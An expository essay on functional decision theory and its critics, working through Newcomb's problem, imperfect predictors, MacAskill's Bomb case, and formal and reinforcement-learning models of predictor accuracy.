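Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed FDT as a single rule that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion. In *Functional Decision Theory*, they write EDT, CDT and FDT as three ways of calculating an expected value. Let V be the value of the outcome, a an act, and x whatever the agent has observed. The agent picks the a with the highest figure:

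EDT: E(V | act = a, x)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a), x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's beliefs. Under EDT, she supposes she has learned that she does a, and updates all her other beliefs to fit. The *do* operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value and changes only the variables downstream of it in a graph. CDT applies it to the physical act, in a graph of causes. FDT applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure, in a graph G that includes mathematical connections as well as causal ones.

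With a 99 percent reliable predictor, G has one arrow from the output to the agent's act and another from the output to the prediction. If she sets the output to "one box", the probability of the million is 0.99, and if she sets it to "both", it is 0.01. EDT would use the same probabilities, so she takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, there is no arrow from the output to cancer, so the risk of cancer is the same whichever output she sets, and she smokes.

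Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that these arrows represent *subjunctive dependence*. A working calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, although neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection, since buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is related to the agent as one calculator is to the other. Errors in the model weaken the dependence without removing it.

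The calculation needs G, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for finding it. They describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a peer-reviewed statement of FDT, relies on the same notion of subjunctive dependence. It is easy to see that the arrow belongs in the graph for a perfect simulation and not for a lesion, but most ways of predicting people involve neither.

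### The Scots and the English

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Will MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only the chooser's nationality. Alternatively, the predictor might know how she has acted before, or it might have painted the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave the box behind. Each method could beat chance without running or representing her decision procedure. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats the correlation like the one between smoking and cancer, and recommends taking both boxes.

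MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are of this kind. If so, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate it. Relaxing the theory to cover predictors that run a merely similar procedure doesn't help, because someone who glances at a passport isn't running a similar procedure either. Without an account of subjunctive dependence, nobody could check a defender's claim that the prediction still depends subjunctively on the choice. MacAskill concludes that FDT is largely a promise of a new decision theory that has yet to be worked out.

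If the chooser knows the predictor's method, though, EDT also recommends taking both boxes, as FDT does. A Scot who knows what the predictor expects of Scots learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice, like a participant in Neal's design who knows her own group. EDT and FDT disagree only if the chooser doesn't know the method, or knows it but doesn't know her own nationality.

Abram Demski, who favours theories like FDT, commented on MacAskill's draft that he doubts anyone should want to take one box against such weak prediction methods. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, where the choice is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, where the prediction depends on the decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares already count the version with two transparent boxes as functional, even though the chooser can see the contents and so the choice gives no evidence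 about them. Demski thinks they could also accept that some evidential problems are not functional.

MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation. For some people, including Neal and the economist Scott Sumner, it clearly does depend on how the predictor works. FDT fits these people's judgements better than those of someone who would take one box whenever the predictor had a good record.

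Demski also suggests that a prediction based on nationality might depend on the chooser's procedure after all. Suppose she is a Scot inclined to take both boxes, partly because of a fairy tale that 10 percent of Scots read as children. If she imagines her procedure leading her to take one box instead, she should perhaps imagine those 10 percent taking one box too. Whether this changes the prediction depends on how the predictor uses its statistics. Suppose it predicts that every Scot will do what most Scots do. A rise in one-boxing from 70 to 80 percent would leave the prediction unchanged, but a rise from 45 to 55 percent would give one-boxers a majority, and the predictor would fill the box for every Scot.

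A predictor could also make a random prediction for each Scot, predicting one-boxing with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box. The imagined switch would then raise the chance of the million by ten percentage points. With the standard prizes, FDT requires a rise of only a tenth of a percentage point, so one Scot in a thousand reasoning exactly as she does would be enough. This assumes that the predictor's statistics include those people's choices. It also assumes that those people run the same procedure as she does, and FDT has no agreed way to establish that.

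### Two predictors that are right equally often

Let D be the amount by which the probability of the million rises when the agent imagines her procedure giving "one box" instead of "both". FDT then recommends one-boxing when

D > K/M

This condition has the same form as EDT's, with D in place of a + b − 1. The two quantities can differ widely for the same predictor, as two examples show.

Predictor A simulates the chooser perfectly 40 percent of the time and tosses a coin the other 60 percent. It is right every time it simulates and half the time it tosses a coin, so its reliability is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

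Predictor B knows only whether each person is Scottish or English. Half the people it faces are Scottish, and 70 percent of Scots take one box, compared with 30 percent of the English. It predicts that every Scot will take one box and every English person will take two, so its reliability is also 0.7 for both choices. Suppose the chooser was adopted and doesn't know her nationality, and that nobody in B's statistics uses her decision procedure.

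| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| a + b − 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 |
| EDT | One box | One box |
| CDT, if the chooser is sure she is not a simulation | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| FDT | One box | Both boxes |

Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $700,000 and two-boxing $301,000 against either predictor. FDT gives the same figures for predictor A. For predictor B, FDT holds fixed her 50 percent chance of being Scottish, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

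FDT would recommend taking both boxes even if B were much more accurate. If 99 percent of Scots took one box and 99 percent of the English took both, for example, B would be right 99 percent of the time. But if A ran its simulation only once in 500 cases, its reliability would be 0.501 and D would be 0.002. That is still twice what FDT requires for one-boxing, so FDT would recommend taking one box.

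A chooser may know that a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without knowing whether it works like A or like B. If c is her credence that it works like A, averaging over the two possibilities gives D = 0.4c. With the standard prizes, FDT recommends one-boxing when c is above 0.0025, or one in 400. So even if MacAskill is right that most methods of prediction involve nothing like a simulation, a follower of FDT who doesn't know the method would usually take one box. If the larger prize were only ten times the smaller, c would have to exceed one quarter, and the method would matter much more.

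### When a process becomes a predictor

MacAskill's next objection is that FDT has to draw a sharp line where there isn't one. He imagines a physical process S, like the lesion, that makes people more likely to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. Nobody predicts anything, so FDT recommends taking both. Now suppose S affects the money through another agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make the chooser take one box, and fills the box for that reason. MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT would now take one box, and he finds it arbitrary that adding an agent to the causal chain should matter so much. The agent might also understand only partly what it was doing, or not at all. In a second version, S itself gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, and at some point a tiny physical change would have to reverse FDT's recommendation.

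The first version seems weaker than the second, because FDT's recommendation needn't depend on whether an agent is involved. It should depend on how the agent gets from S to a prediction. If the agent looks up how often people with S took one box, it is using group statistics, and FDT should still recommend taking both. It is modelling her procedure if it instead works through how someone with S would reason about the boxes. An unthinking machine could use either method.

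Demski replies that under every theory of expected value, a small change can flip which act is recommended. A person who compares an act worth 0.999 with one worth 1 will change her choice if the first improves slightly. A small causal change can also flip CDT's advice. If a coin determines whether the choice will affect the contents of the box, slightly adjusting the coin's bias can change what CDT recommends, even if everything EDT considers stays the same.

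This is a good reply when D changes gradually. Suppose Predictor A simulates the chooser with probability s and otherwise tosses a coin, so that D = s. When s is 0.0009, FDT favours two-boxing by $100, and when s is 0.0011, it favours one-boxing by $100. Near the switch, the two choices are worth almost the same, so little is at stake. MacAskill could answer that his process either runs her procedure or doesn't. A tiny change to S might then take D from 0 to 1, and one-boxing would go from $1,000 behind to $999,000 ahead.

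But CDT's advice can change just as sharply. If a hidden trapdoor removes the million whenever someone takes both boxes, cutting a wire to the trapdoor switches CDT's advice from taking one box to taking both. Nobody objects, because the wire's effect is clear. FDT's problem is that no one has found an equivalent of the wire or shown how to measure D for a process that only partly resembles her reasoning.

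### The two calculators

FDT relies on facts about which processes run the same algorithm, and MacAskill doubts that there are any. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. The foreign calculator may work out the sum and then reverse its sign, or people there may use the minus sign for positive numbers, in which case both calculators do the same sum. The hardware doesn't determine which description is right. If that is generally so, whether a simulation runs the chooser's algorithm, and therefore FDT's advice, depends on how somebody decides to read the simulation's output.

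A second worry is that a generous definition would count too many processes as the same. If the US economy happened to have a structure that could be mapped onto the chooser's algorithm, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

Demski admits that this is a big challenge. He points out that people who use probabilities already accept that a decision problem can look different to two reasonable people, and suggests treating the connections in G as subjective in the same way. He adds that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. He also thinks we need facts about computation for other reasons, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering, and that a good account of these facts would not connect the chooser to the economy.

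The blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeats the calculator example in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). One reader replied that the philosopher David Chalmers has a plausible account of when two physical systems implement the same algorithm, and that the calculators implement the same algorithm with different labels.

The labels seem harmless in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor's simulation prints "two" whenever the chooser would take one box, and the machinery puts in the million whenever the simulation prints "two". The box is then full for one-boxers, whatever anyone thinks the word means, because the machinery that fills the box determines which reading matters. The example of the economy is harder to answer, since a sufficiently contrived mapping can connect almost any two complicated processes. FDT would need a reason to ignore contrived mappings.

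### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known example concerns a predictor that has made a mistake. A man must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if he takes it he will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated him and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. He is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict him again, so his choice can't affect how others treat him.

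CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if his procedure output "Left", the simulation would also have taken Left and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, which he considers a basic constraint on any decision theory. Under this constraint, a person who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff.

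If the man takes Left, the predictor was wrong about him. Under CDT and EDT, its general accuracy has stopped mattering, because he knows where the bomb is. Under FDT, it keeps all its weight. Let e be the error rate and H the dollar value he puts on not burning to death. A plan to take Left costs him eH on average, and a plan to take Right costs $100, so FDT recommends Left when

e < $100/H

If H is $10 million, FDT recommends Left only if the predictor errs less than once in 100,000 cases. At MacAskill's error rate, FDT recommends Left unless H is more than $100 trillion trillion.

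FDT handles evidence the same way when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor fills the second box only for people it predicts would leave the thousand on seeing that box full. An FDT agent who sees the million asks what follows if her procedure outputs "one box" or "both" on seeing a full box, rather than concluding that the million is certainly hers. With a 99 percent predictor, the first output is worth about $990,000 and the second $11,000, so she leaves the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares note that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure, and they distrust intuitions that favour paying the driver but taking both boxes.

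Demski defends FDT's advice in Bomb by judging policies before the evidence arrives. A policy of taking Left does better than a policy of taking Right in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. He compares someone who objects after seeing the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at those odds and then complains that it was a bad bet. He also thinks a decision problem should specify how people come to face it. That history supplies the probabilities for judging a policy, and given those probabilities, someone who takes Left will almost never see a bomb.

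MacAskill had tested this standard on a man who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill argued that, judged by his earlier beliefs, the man should order avocado. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what a person learns. Before the man tasted either, his best policy was to order whichever he turned out to prefer, so he should now order hummus. In most situations, following the policy that was best in advance is also the best act afterwards. It may not be when, as in Bomb, a predictor's response to the policy determines what the person will see.

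The gambler comparison shows that the policy was a good bet, but it doesn't fully answer MacAskill's objection. A gambler who has lost can't take back the stake, whereas the man in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. MacAskill would say that the man may have had good reason to become someone who takes Left, but that taking Left is still irrational. The disagreement is about whether a theory of rational choice should evaluate the policy or the act, and no level of predictor accuracy would settle that.

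Another commenter pointed out that the case also depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so a man who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made one of its rare errors. He can take Right without giving up the policy of taking Left when there is no bomb, so FDT has no reason to recommend burning. If the simulation did see a bomb, the man can't tell whether he is the simulation. Someone who cared equally about both versions of himself might take Left, but someone who cared only about his own fate would take Right, since he loses nothing by paying if he is the simulation.

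Another comment was that the man has more likely been misinformed about the predictor. As a claim about the evidence, this must be right. By the rule of succession, he would need about a trillion trillion correct predictions to justify such a low error rate. Suppose he takes Left and initially thought there was a one in a million chance that the predictor just tosses a coin. Once he sees the bomb, a coin toss is about 500 quadrillion times as likely as a rare error by a genuine predictor, so he should give the stated accuracy almost no credence.

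But FDT evaluates the policy using his original suspicion, under which someone who takes Left has only a one in two million chance of finding a bomb. If H is $10 million, the average cost of that risk is $5, so FDT still recommends Left. The suspicion changes the recommendation only if H is above $200 million.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives an example that doesn't need such extreme accuracy. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor that is right 99.9 percent of the time simulates each sleeper and wakes only those it expects to cut off their own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, although the person has been awake for decades. The calculation is the same as for the hitchhiker, with waking up in place of the rescue and the leg in place of the payment. If waking is worth ten times as much as the leg, FDT recommends the amputation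 at any reliability above 0.526. Many people would pay the driver but very few would cut off a leg, and it isn't obvious which reaction should carry more weight.

### Supposing that mathematics were different

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He finds FDT's recommendations absurd, but accepts that he can't prove this from neutral premises. His more technical objection is that nobody knows how to do the calculation FDT requires.

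An FDT agent who takes one box has to imagine her procedure giving a different output for the same input, which is mathematically impossible because the procedure is a function. When mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as a largest prime number, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT worked like this, anything would follow from supposing that it recommended two boxes, including that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. MacAskill adds that a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 might have no atoms.

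Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for it to be false. They regard the difficulty as technical, and note that people can to some extent recognize when others are predicting them. Their comparison is reasonable while the agent is deliberating and doesn't yet know what her procedure will output. But it doesn't tell her what else to change when she imagines a different output, which she needs to know when the predictor knows only her nationality.

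Demski replies that CDT also takes its graph of causes as given. He wonders whether mathematical connections might sometimes be easier to find than causal ones. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might learn that it controls the simulation more readily than it learns that the two run on separate computers. He may be right about exact copies, but CDT has an advantage in all other cases, because scientists have long experience of finding causes by experiment.

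Schwarz also connects the dispute to accuracy. Suppose a two-boxer is looking at an empty box and asks what would have happened if she had taken only that box. In ordinary English, the natural answer is that she would have got nothing. If the predictor is highly reliable, Schwarz allows a second reading, on which she would have got a million because the predictor would have foreseen her choice. He finds the first reading much more natural when the predictor is less reliable. This may be part of why one-boxing seems more sensible against a nearly perfect predictor. But this point concerns how people understand a sentence, and FDT is supposed to apply even to a predictor that is right slightly more than half the time.

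*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that FDT gives no advice unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the chooser's algorithm. If the predictor's program is merely similar, nobody can say what it would output in an impossible world where the chooser's algorithm gave a different answer. The essay considers using ordinary probabilities instead, so that the chooser asks how much money she should expect if she learned that her algorithm takes one box. But this rule is a version of EDT, since it would recommend one-boxing if the predictor relied on a gene that is common among one-boxers, and not smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

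Limiting the rule to correlations with other algorithms fails too. An algorithm could check people for the lesion, then damage the health of those who have it and make them more likely to smoke. The chooser's output would correlate with that algorithm's output, so the rule would again imply that she should not smoke. This is a convincing argument against defining a predictor as any algorithm whose output matches the choice. A definition based on what the algorithm examines might still work, since this one examines a lesion, not how the person decides.

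The essay also objects that if a simulation and some other method always gave the same predictions, FDT's advice would still depend on which one the predictor used. CDT also treats perfectly correlated things differently, which can be reasonable. A barometer's needle and the air pressure move together, but only a change in the pressure affects the weather. FDT's defenders have the harder task of explaining what distinguishes the two prediction methods.

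### Looking for a usable test

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to imagine a mathematical impossibility, when she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Such people could exist, so this supposition isn't impossible. *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, a 2020 post, presents a similar idea in terms of computer programs. According to a reader's summary, a prediction depends subjunctively on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that would still hold if different source code were chosen for the agent.

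This suggests testing whether the prediction would change if, before the predictor gathered its evidence, we changed how the chooser decides and left everything else about her the same. The prediction would change if it came from a simulator or a driver who can read faces, but not if it were based only on her being Scottish, on a gene, or on the views of her old professor. The test also works for the algorithm that checks for a lesion, whose prediction would stay the same because changing how a person decides doesn't remove the lesion. The test gives a D of 0.4 for Predictor A and 0 for Predictor B.

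Traits that come partly from the way a person thinks are a less clear case. A woman who reasoned differently might have joined a different church or borrowed different library books, and a predictor could use those records. Whether changing her reasoning would alter the prediction depends on how early we imagine the change. A change in childhood might also change her records, but a change the day before the prediction would not. The reader who summarized the post liked its test but called it imperfect, because FDT should also apply to humans, who don't choose their source code in any obvious sense.

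The test also fails in a case that matters a great deal to Yudkowsky and Soares. In their paper, an FDT agent cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma with her psychological twin because both run the same procedure. If we changed only her procedure, her twin would act as before, so the test picks out predictors who examine her but misses her replicas. To include the twin, we would have to change every copy of the procedure at once, and we would again have to decide what counts as a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares considered asking what would happen if the agent used a different procedure, but rejected the idea for a related reason. The predictor has modelled her actual procedure, so she would still have to imagine its predictions changing to match the substitute.

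Changing every copy also has odd results. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. On this reading, FDT can give a man reason to accept a miserable life because of his connection with his father, who was not a predictor in any ordinary sense.

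A pragmatic version of FDT, published in July 2026, does without a definition of when two algorithms are the same. The agent starts with what CDT recommends, then looks for another process whose inputs and outputs she can match to her own, allowing for different labels. If she could do better by changing her behaviour in light of that match, she does so. Otherwise, she follows CDT. The foreign calculator matches the ordinary one once she allows for the minus signs. The US economy doesn't affect her choice, because nobody has shown her a match she could use.

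Against the predictor that knows only her nationality, this agent takes both boxes, because her decision can't change her nationality. Scots who do the same get the best result, because the predictor expects them to take one box. Against a shrewd human judge she usually takes both, and against a full simulation she takes one. If she could tell for certain whether she was inside the simulation, she would take one box there and both in reality. The advice changes more than once as the predictor improves, and under this proposal that is the right result.

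This is the most usable of the repairs, because an agent can apply it without reasoning about impossible worlds. But it relies heavily on judgement. Finding a match can require formal proof, experiment or common sense, and the proposal has no rule for deciding when an approximate match is good enough. Two people with different abilities could face the same predictor, with the same track record, and reach opposite conclusions because only one had worked out how it made its predictions.

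## Formal models of an imperfect predictor

FDT recommends one-boxing against only some predictors, and a chooser may not know which kind they face. Mathematical models of Newcomb's problem usually avoid this difficulty because the modeller sets the predictor's accuracy. The modeller can do this in several ways, and the same accuracy can support different recommendations, depending on what the modeller lets the choice affect.

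### Fearful and Realist

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. (Benford worked with Newcomb, who told him that he would take one box because he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being".) Let y be the choice and g the prediction. A joint probability distribution gives the chance of each of the four combinations of g and y, and there are two ways to split it into factors:

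P(g, y) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(g, y) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Both equations hold for any two variables. Wolpert and Benford turn each into a game by letting the predictor control one factor and the chooser control the other.

A character they call Fearful plays the first game. The predictor sets P(g | y), the probability of each prediction given each choice, so its reliability R belongs here. Fearful sets P(y) by taking one box with some probability p. His expected winnings are

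pRM + (1 − p)[K + (1 − R)M]

With the standard prizes, they are highest at p = 1 whenever R is above 0.5005, so Fearful takes one box.

A second character, Realist, uses the second equation. The predictor sets only P(g), which means that it predicts one-boxing with some probability q. Realist sets P(y | g), but he doesn't know the prediction, so he has to use the same p whatever it is. His expected winnings are

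qM + (1 − p)K

They are highest at p = 0 for every q, so Realist takes both boxes.

The chooser cannot act independently of the prediction in a game that fixes the predictor's accuracy at R for each choice. Suppose R is 0.8 and the chooser tries to take one box half the time, whatever the prediction. Independence would require the predictor to expect two-boxing equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers, but it expects two-boxing for 20 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers. These rates, 1 − R and R, are equal only when R is one half. Likewise, if a chooser takes both boxes three quarters of the time regardless of the prediction, no predictor can always be right.

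Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a "red herring" because the conflict arises at every reliability above one half. They conclude that accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox, meaning that no level of accuracy makes the two games compatible. Fearful's best choice still depends on accuracy. In a longer version of the paper, they acknowledge that he should take one box only if the predictor is accurate enough.

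In the longer version, they also try three ways of merging the games. Giving both players their powers from both games leads to contradictions, and so does letting the predictor set P(g | y) while the chooser sets P(y | g). Letting the chooser set P(y) and the predictor set P(g) is consistent, but it only reproduces Realist's game.

These contradictions arise only if the chooser might take either one box or both. If someone is certain to take one box, the choice never varies, so it is independent of the prediction. Wolpert and Benford allow for this exception and note that, of the two certain choices, one-boxing pays more against a perfect predictor. Their result therefore applies less to people who have firmly made up their minds than to people who randomize.

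### The missing skill

Neal replies that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, a predictor with some skill. When choice and prediction are independent, a + b − 1 is zero, and the predictor is no better than a stranger who predicts two-boxing for everyone. Two-boxers don't have to assume the predictor lacks skill, since they can accept Fearful's joint distribution and still take both boxes.

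Suppose that R is 0.9 and that, before deciding, the chooser thinks either choice equally likely. The joint distribution is then:

| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A follower of EDT compares the rows. The opaque box contains the million in 90 percent of the one-boxing cases and 10 percent of the two-boxing cases, so EDT recommends taking one box. A follower of CDT adds up the first column, gets a probability of one half that the box contains the million, and uses that probability for both choices, so two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher. The two theories disagree even though they use the same distribution and the predictor is skilled.

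This is a strong objection to the claim that the paradox disappears once somebody specifies the probabilities. Wolpert and Benford could answer that the table is an incomplete specification, because it leaves open what stays fixed when the chooser changes p. Taking one box more often makes the million more likely if P(g | y) stays fixed, but not if P(g) does. But choosing between these assumptions looks much like deciding what the choice can affect, and Wolpert and Benford wanted to resolve the paradox without relying on causation.

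They also say that nothing in their analysis changes if the "prediction" comes after the choice, even in the extreme case where the predictor simply watches what the chooser does. The equations are indeed the same, but CDT's recommendation can differ. If the predictor fills the box after watching the choice, the choice causes the contents and CDT recommends taking one box, whereas in the usual case it recommends taking both.

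A later paper in the journal *Synthese* also finds the original problem incomplete, but identifies the missing information as causal. According to its announcement, *New publication in Synthese*, the paper also corrects Wolpert and Benford's formal proof. But Nozick had already specified that the choice doesn't affect the boxes, so it isn't clear what other causal fact a two-boxer would need.

### A program that discards wrong guesses

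Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, write Newcomb's problem as a short computer program. They think many disputes about probability puzzles come from ambiguous wording, and that a precise language would settle them. In their language, some instructions draw random values, and the OBSERVE instruction deletes every possibility that doesn't fit a stated condition.

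The prizes are $1 and $10. To represent a perfect predictor, the program draws a prediction and a choice independently, with both options equally likely. It then deletes the cases where they differ. The remaining one-boxers all have $10 and the remaining two-boxers all have $1.

For a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time, the program adds a true-or-false variable called "correctness". This is true with probability 4/5 if the prediction matches the choice and 1/5 if it doesn't. The program then observes that it is true:

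| Prediction | Choice | Probability before | Probability left after | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 1/4 | 1/5 | $1 |
| Both boxes | One box | 1/4 | 1/20 | $0 |
| One box | Both boxes | 1/4 | 1/20 | $11 |
| One box | One box | 1/4 | 1/5 | $10 |

Finally, the program observes each choice in turn and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

One-boxing: 4/5 × $10 + 1/5 × $0 = $8

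Two-boxing: 4/5 × $1 + 1/5 × $11 = $3

These are EDT's values for a predictor with an accuracy of 0.8. Di Lavore and colleagues remark that one-boxing makes less sense than with a perfect predictor, since its expected payoff is $8 instead of $10. By EDT's calculation, one-boxing is still the better choice as long as the accuracy is above 0.55.

Conditioning on correctness only correlates the choice with the prediction, which two-boxers accept, so it does not already assume the evidential answer. The chance that the predictor expected one-boxing is still one half afterward, so CDT values one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6. The program reaches the evidential answer when it also conditions on the choice, which raises the chance of the $10 for one-boxing and lowers it for two-boxing.

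A follower of CDT could write a different ending in the same language. The program would keep the prediction but replace the choice it drew earlier with a new one that it never compares with the prediction. It would then return $5 and $6. Writing both endings in the same language makes the disagreement easy to locate, but doesn't show which ending is right. Di Lavore and colleagues say it is generally accepted that a formalization which ignores the correlation gives the wrong answer, but if they mean two-boxing, many philosophers disagree.

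The figure of 4/5 equals the predictor's reliability only because the program starts with both predictions equally likely. If it initially drew "one box" only 10 percent of the time, the same correctness step would make the predictor correct for about 31 percent of one-boxers and 97 percent of two-boxers.

The program also contains nothing that predicts the choice. The predictor guesses at random, and the program discards wrong guesses. Suppose a game-show host filled the box or left it empty on the toss of a coin, then cancelled the game, with no winnings, whenever the contestant's choice didn't match. Taking both boxes would then forfeit the $10 whenever the box was full. CDT would recommend taking one box, which would win $5 on average, compared with 50 cents for taking both. The program is therefore best understood as a way of calculating probabilities, not as a description of how the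 box gets its contents.

### Choosers who toss coins

The program draws the choice at random for convenience, but a real chooser might also randomize, for example by tossing a coin. Under Nozick's rule, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. If it always recognizes these people, someone who tosses a fair coin averages $500. Someone who takes only the opaque box with probability 0.999, and otherwise takes both, averages $1, while someone certain to take only the opaque box gets $1,000,000.

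The rule spares the predictor from having to guess how coins will land. Neal considers it unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. The rule is also hard to apply. He imagines a person who will take one box if the digits of their phone number have an even sum. The choice is effectively random to someone who hasn't added them up, but a predictor that knew the plan and the number could foresee it.

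Aaronson suggested a gentler rule, which Neal describes. If the predictor expects someone to take one box with probability p, it puts the million in the box with probability p. Suppose it always knows p but can't foresee the result of the chooser's random device. The prediction is then correct with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

and the chooser's average winnings are

pM + (1 − p)K

| Probability of taking one box | How often the prediction is correct | Average winnings |
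|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 82% | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | 50% | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | 82% | $100,900 |
| 0 | 100% | $1,000 |

The predictor knows the chooser's policy exactly in every row, yet it is right about a coin-tosser only half the time. Its random draw and the coin are independent, so each of the four combinations of prediction and choice has probability one quarter. Anyone who judged the predictor by its record with coin-tossers would conclude that it had no skill. Neal mentions another scoring rule, which counts a prediction of one-boxing as correct if p is at least one half.

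He notes that under Aaronson's rule, EDT recommends a p of 1 and CDT a p of 0, so the two theories still disagree. But EDT's recommendation applies to the policy. Once a person has decided to toss a coin, how it lands is no evidence about the box, as with Neal's participants who randomize. EDT then recommends taking both boxes however the coin lands.

### An agent that knows the accuracy

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) used a predictor that reads the agent's policy and has variable accuracy. Reinforcement learning is a way of building computer agents that adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't describe their whole environment with a single probability distribution. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of possible descriptions and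 chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst case.

The prizes were again $1 and $10. The agent chose a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, read that policy. It then predicted one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

When α is 1, this equals p, as in Aaronson's rule. When α is 0.5, it is one half regardless of the agent's policy. The predictor's reliability equals α only against agents that always make the same choice, and every predictor in this family is right half the time against an agent that decides by tossing a fair coin.

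The agent receives the $10 whenever the predictor predicts one-boxing, and adds $1 whenever it takes both boxes. Its expected reward is therefore

10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

= 11 − 10α + p[10(2α − 1) − 1]

This rises with p if 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, that is, if α is above 0.55. The best policy is therefore to always take one box when α is above 0.55 and to always take both when it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50 on average. When α is 0.8, one-boxing earns an average of $8 and two-boxing $3, as in Di Lavore and colleagues' program. For these prizes, 0.55 is EDT's break-even reliability.

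Aryal and colleagues ran the agent at different predictor accuracies and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward. This confirms that their software works, but it is little evidence about learning, because they gave the agent the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so that, as they write, "there is nothing to be learned". Because the environment is fully known, the worst case also seems not to matter, and the agent simply maximizes expected reward over policies.

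They compare the agent with CDT and EDT by argument and did not run CDT or EDT agents in this test. A CDT agent would take both boxes and earn less on average when the predictor is accurate. They concede that an EDT agent would also take one box, though for what they regard as the wrong reason, so the test gives the new agent no advantage over EDT.

Their comparisons with ordinary learning agents come from tests that involve no predictor. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines, and the one that usually paid better sometimes carried a small risk of a huge loss. When that risk was nearly always present but the ordinary agent started out 99 percent sure it was absent, its median loss compared with the best policy was about 610 points, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When the risk was nearly always absent and the ordinary agent knew this, it lost 0.4 points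 and the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6.

### Agents that learn from their rewards

An agent that has to learn from experience may do much worse against a policy-reading predictor. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate each action's average reward and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the smaller prize is 5, the larger is 10, and the opaque box is full with probability p, the agent's probability of taking only that box.

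Suppose a learner takes one box 95 percent of the time. One-boxing then pays 9.5 on average and two-boxing pays 14.5. The learner sees that two-boxing pays more and does it more often, so the box is full less often. Both averages fall, but two-boxing stays 5 ahead at every p. If the learner's behavior stops changing, it ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5 a round, when it could have earned 10 by always taking one.

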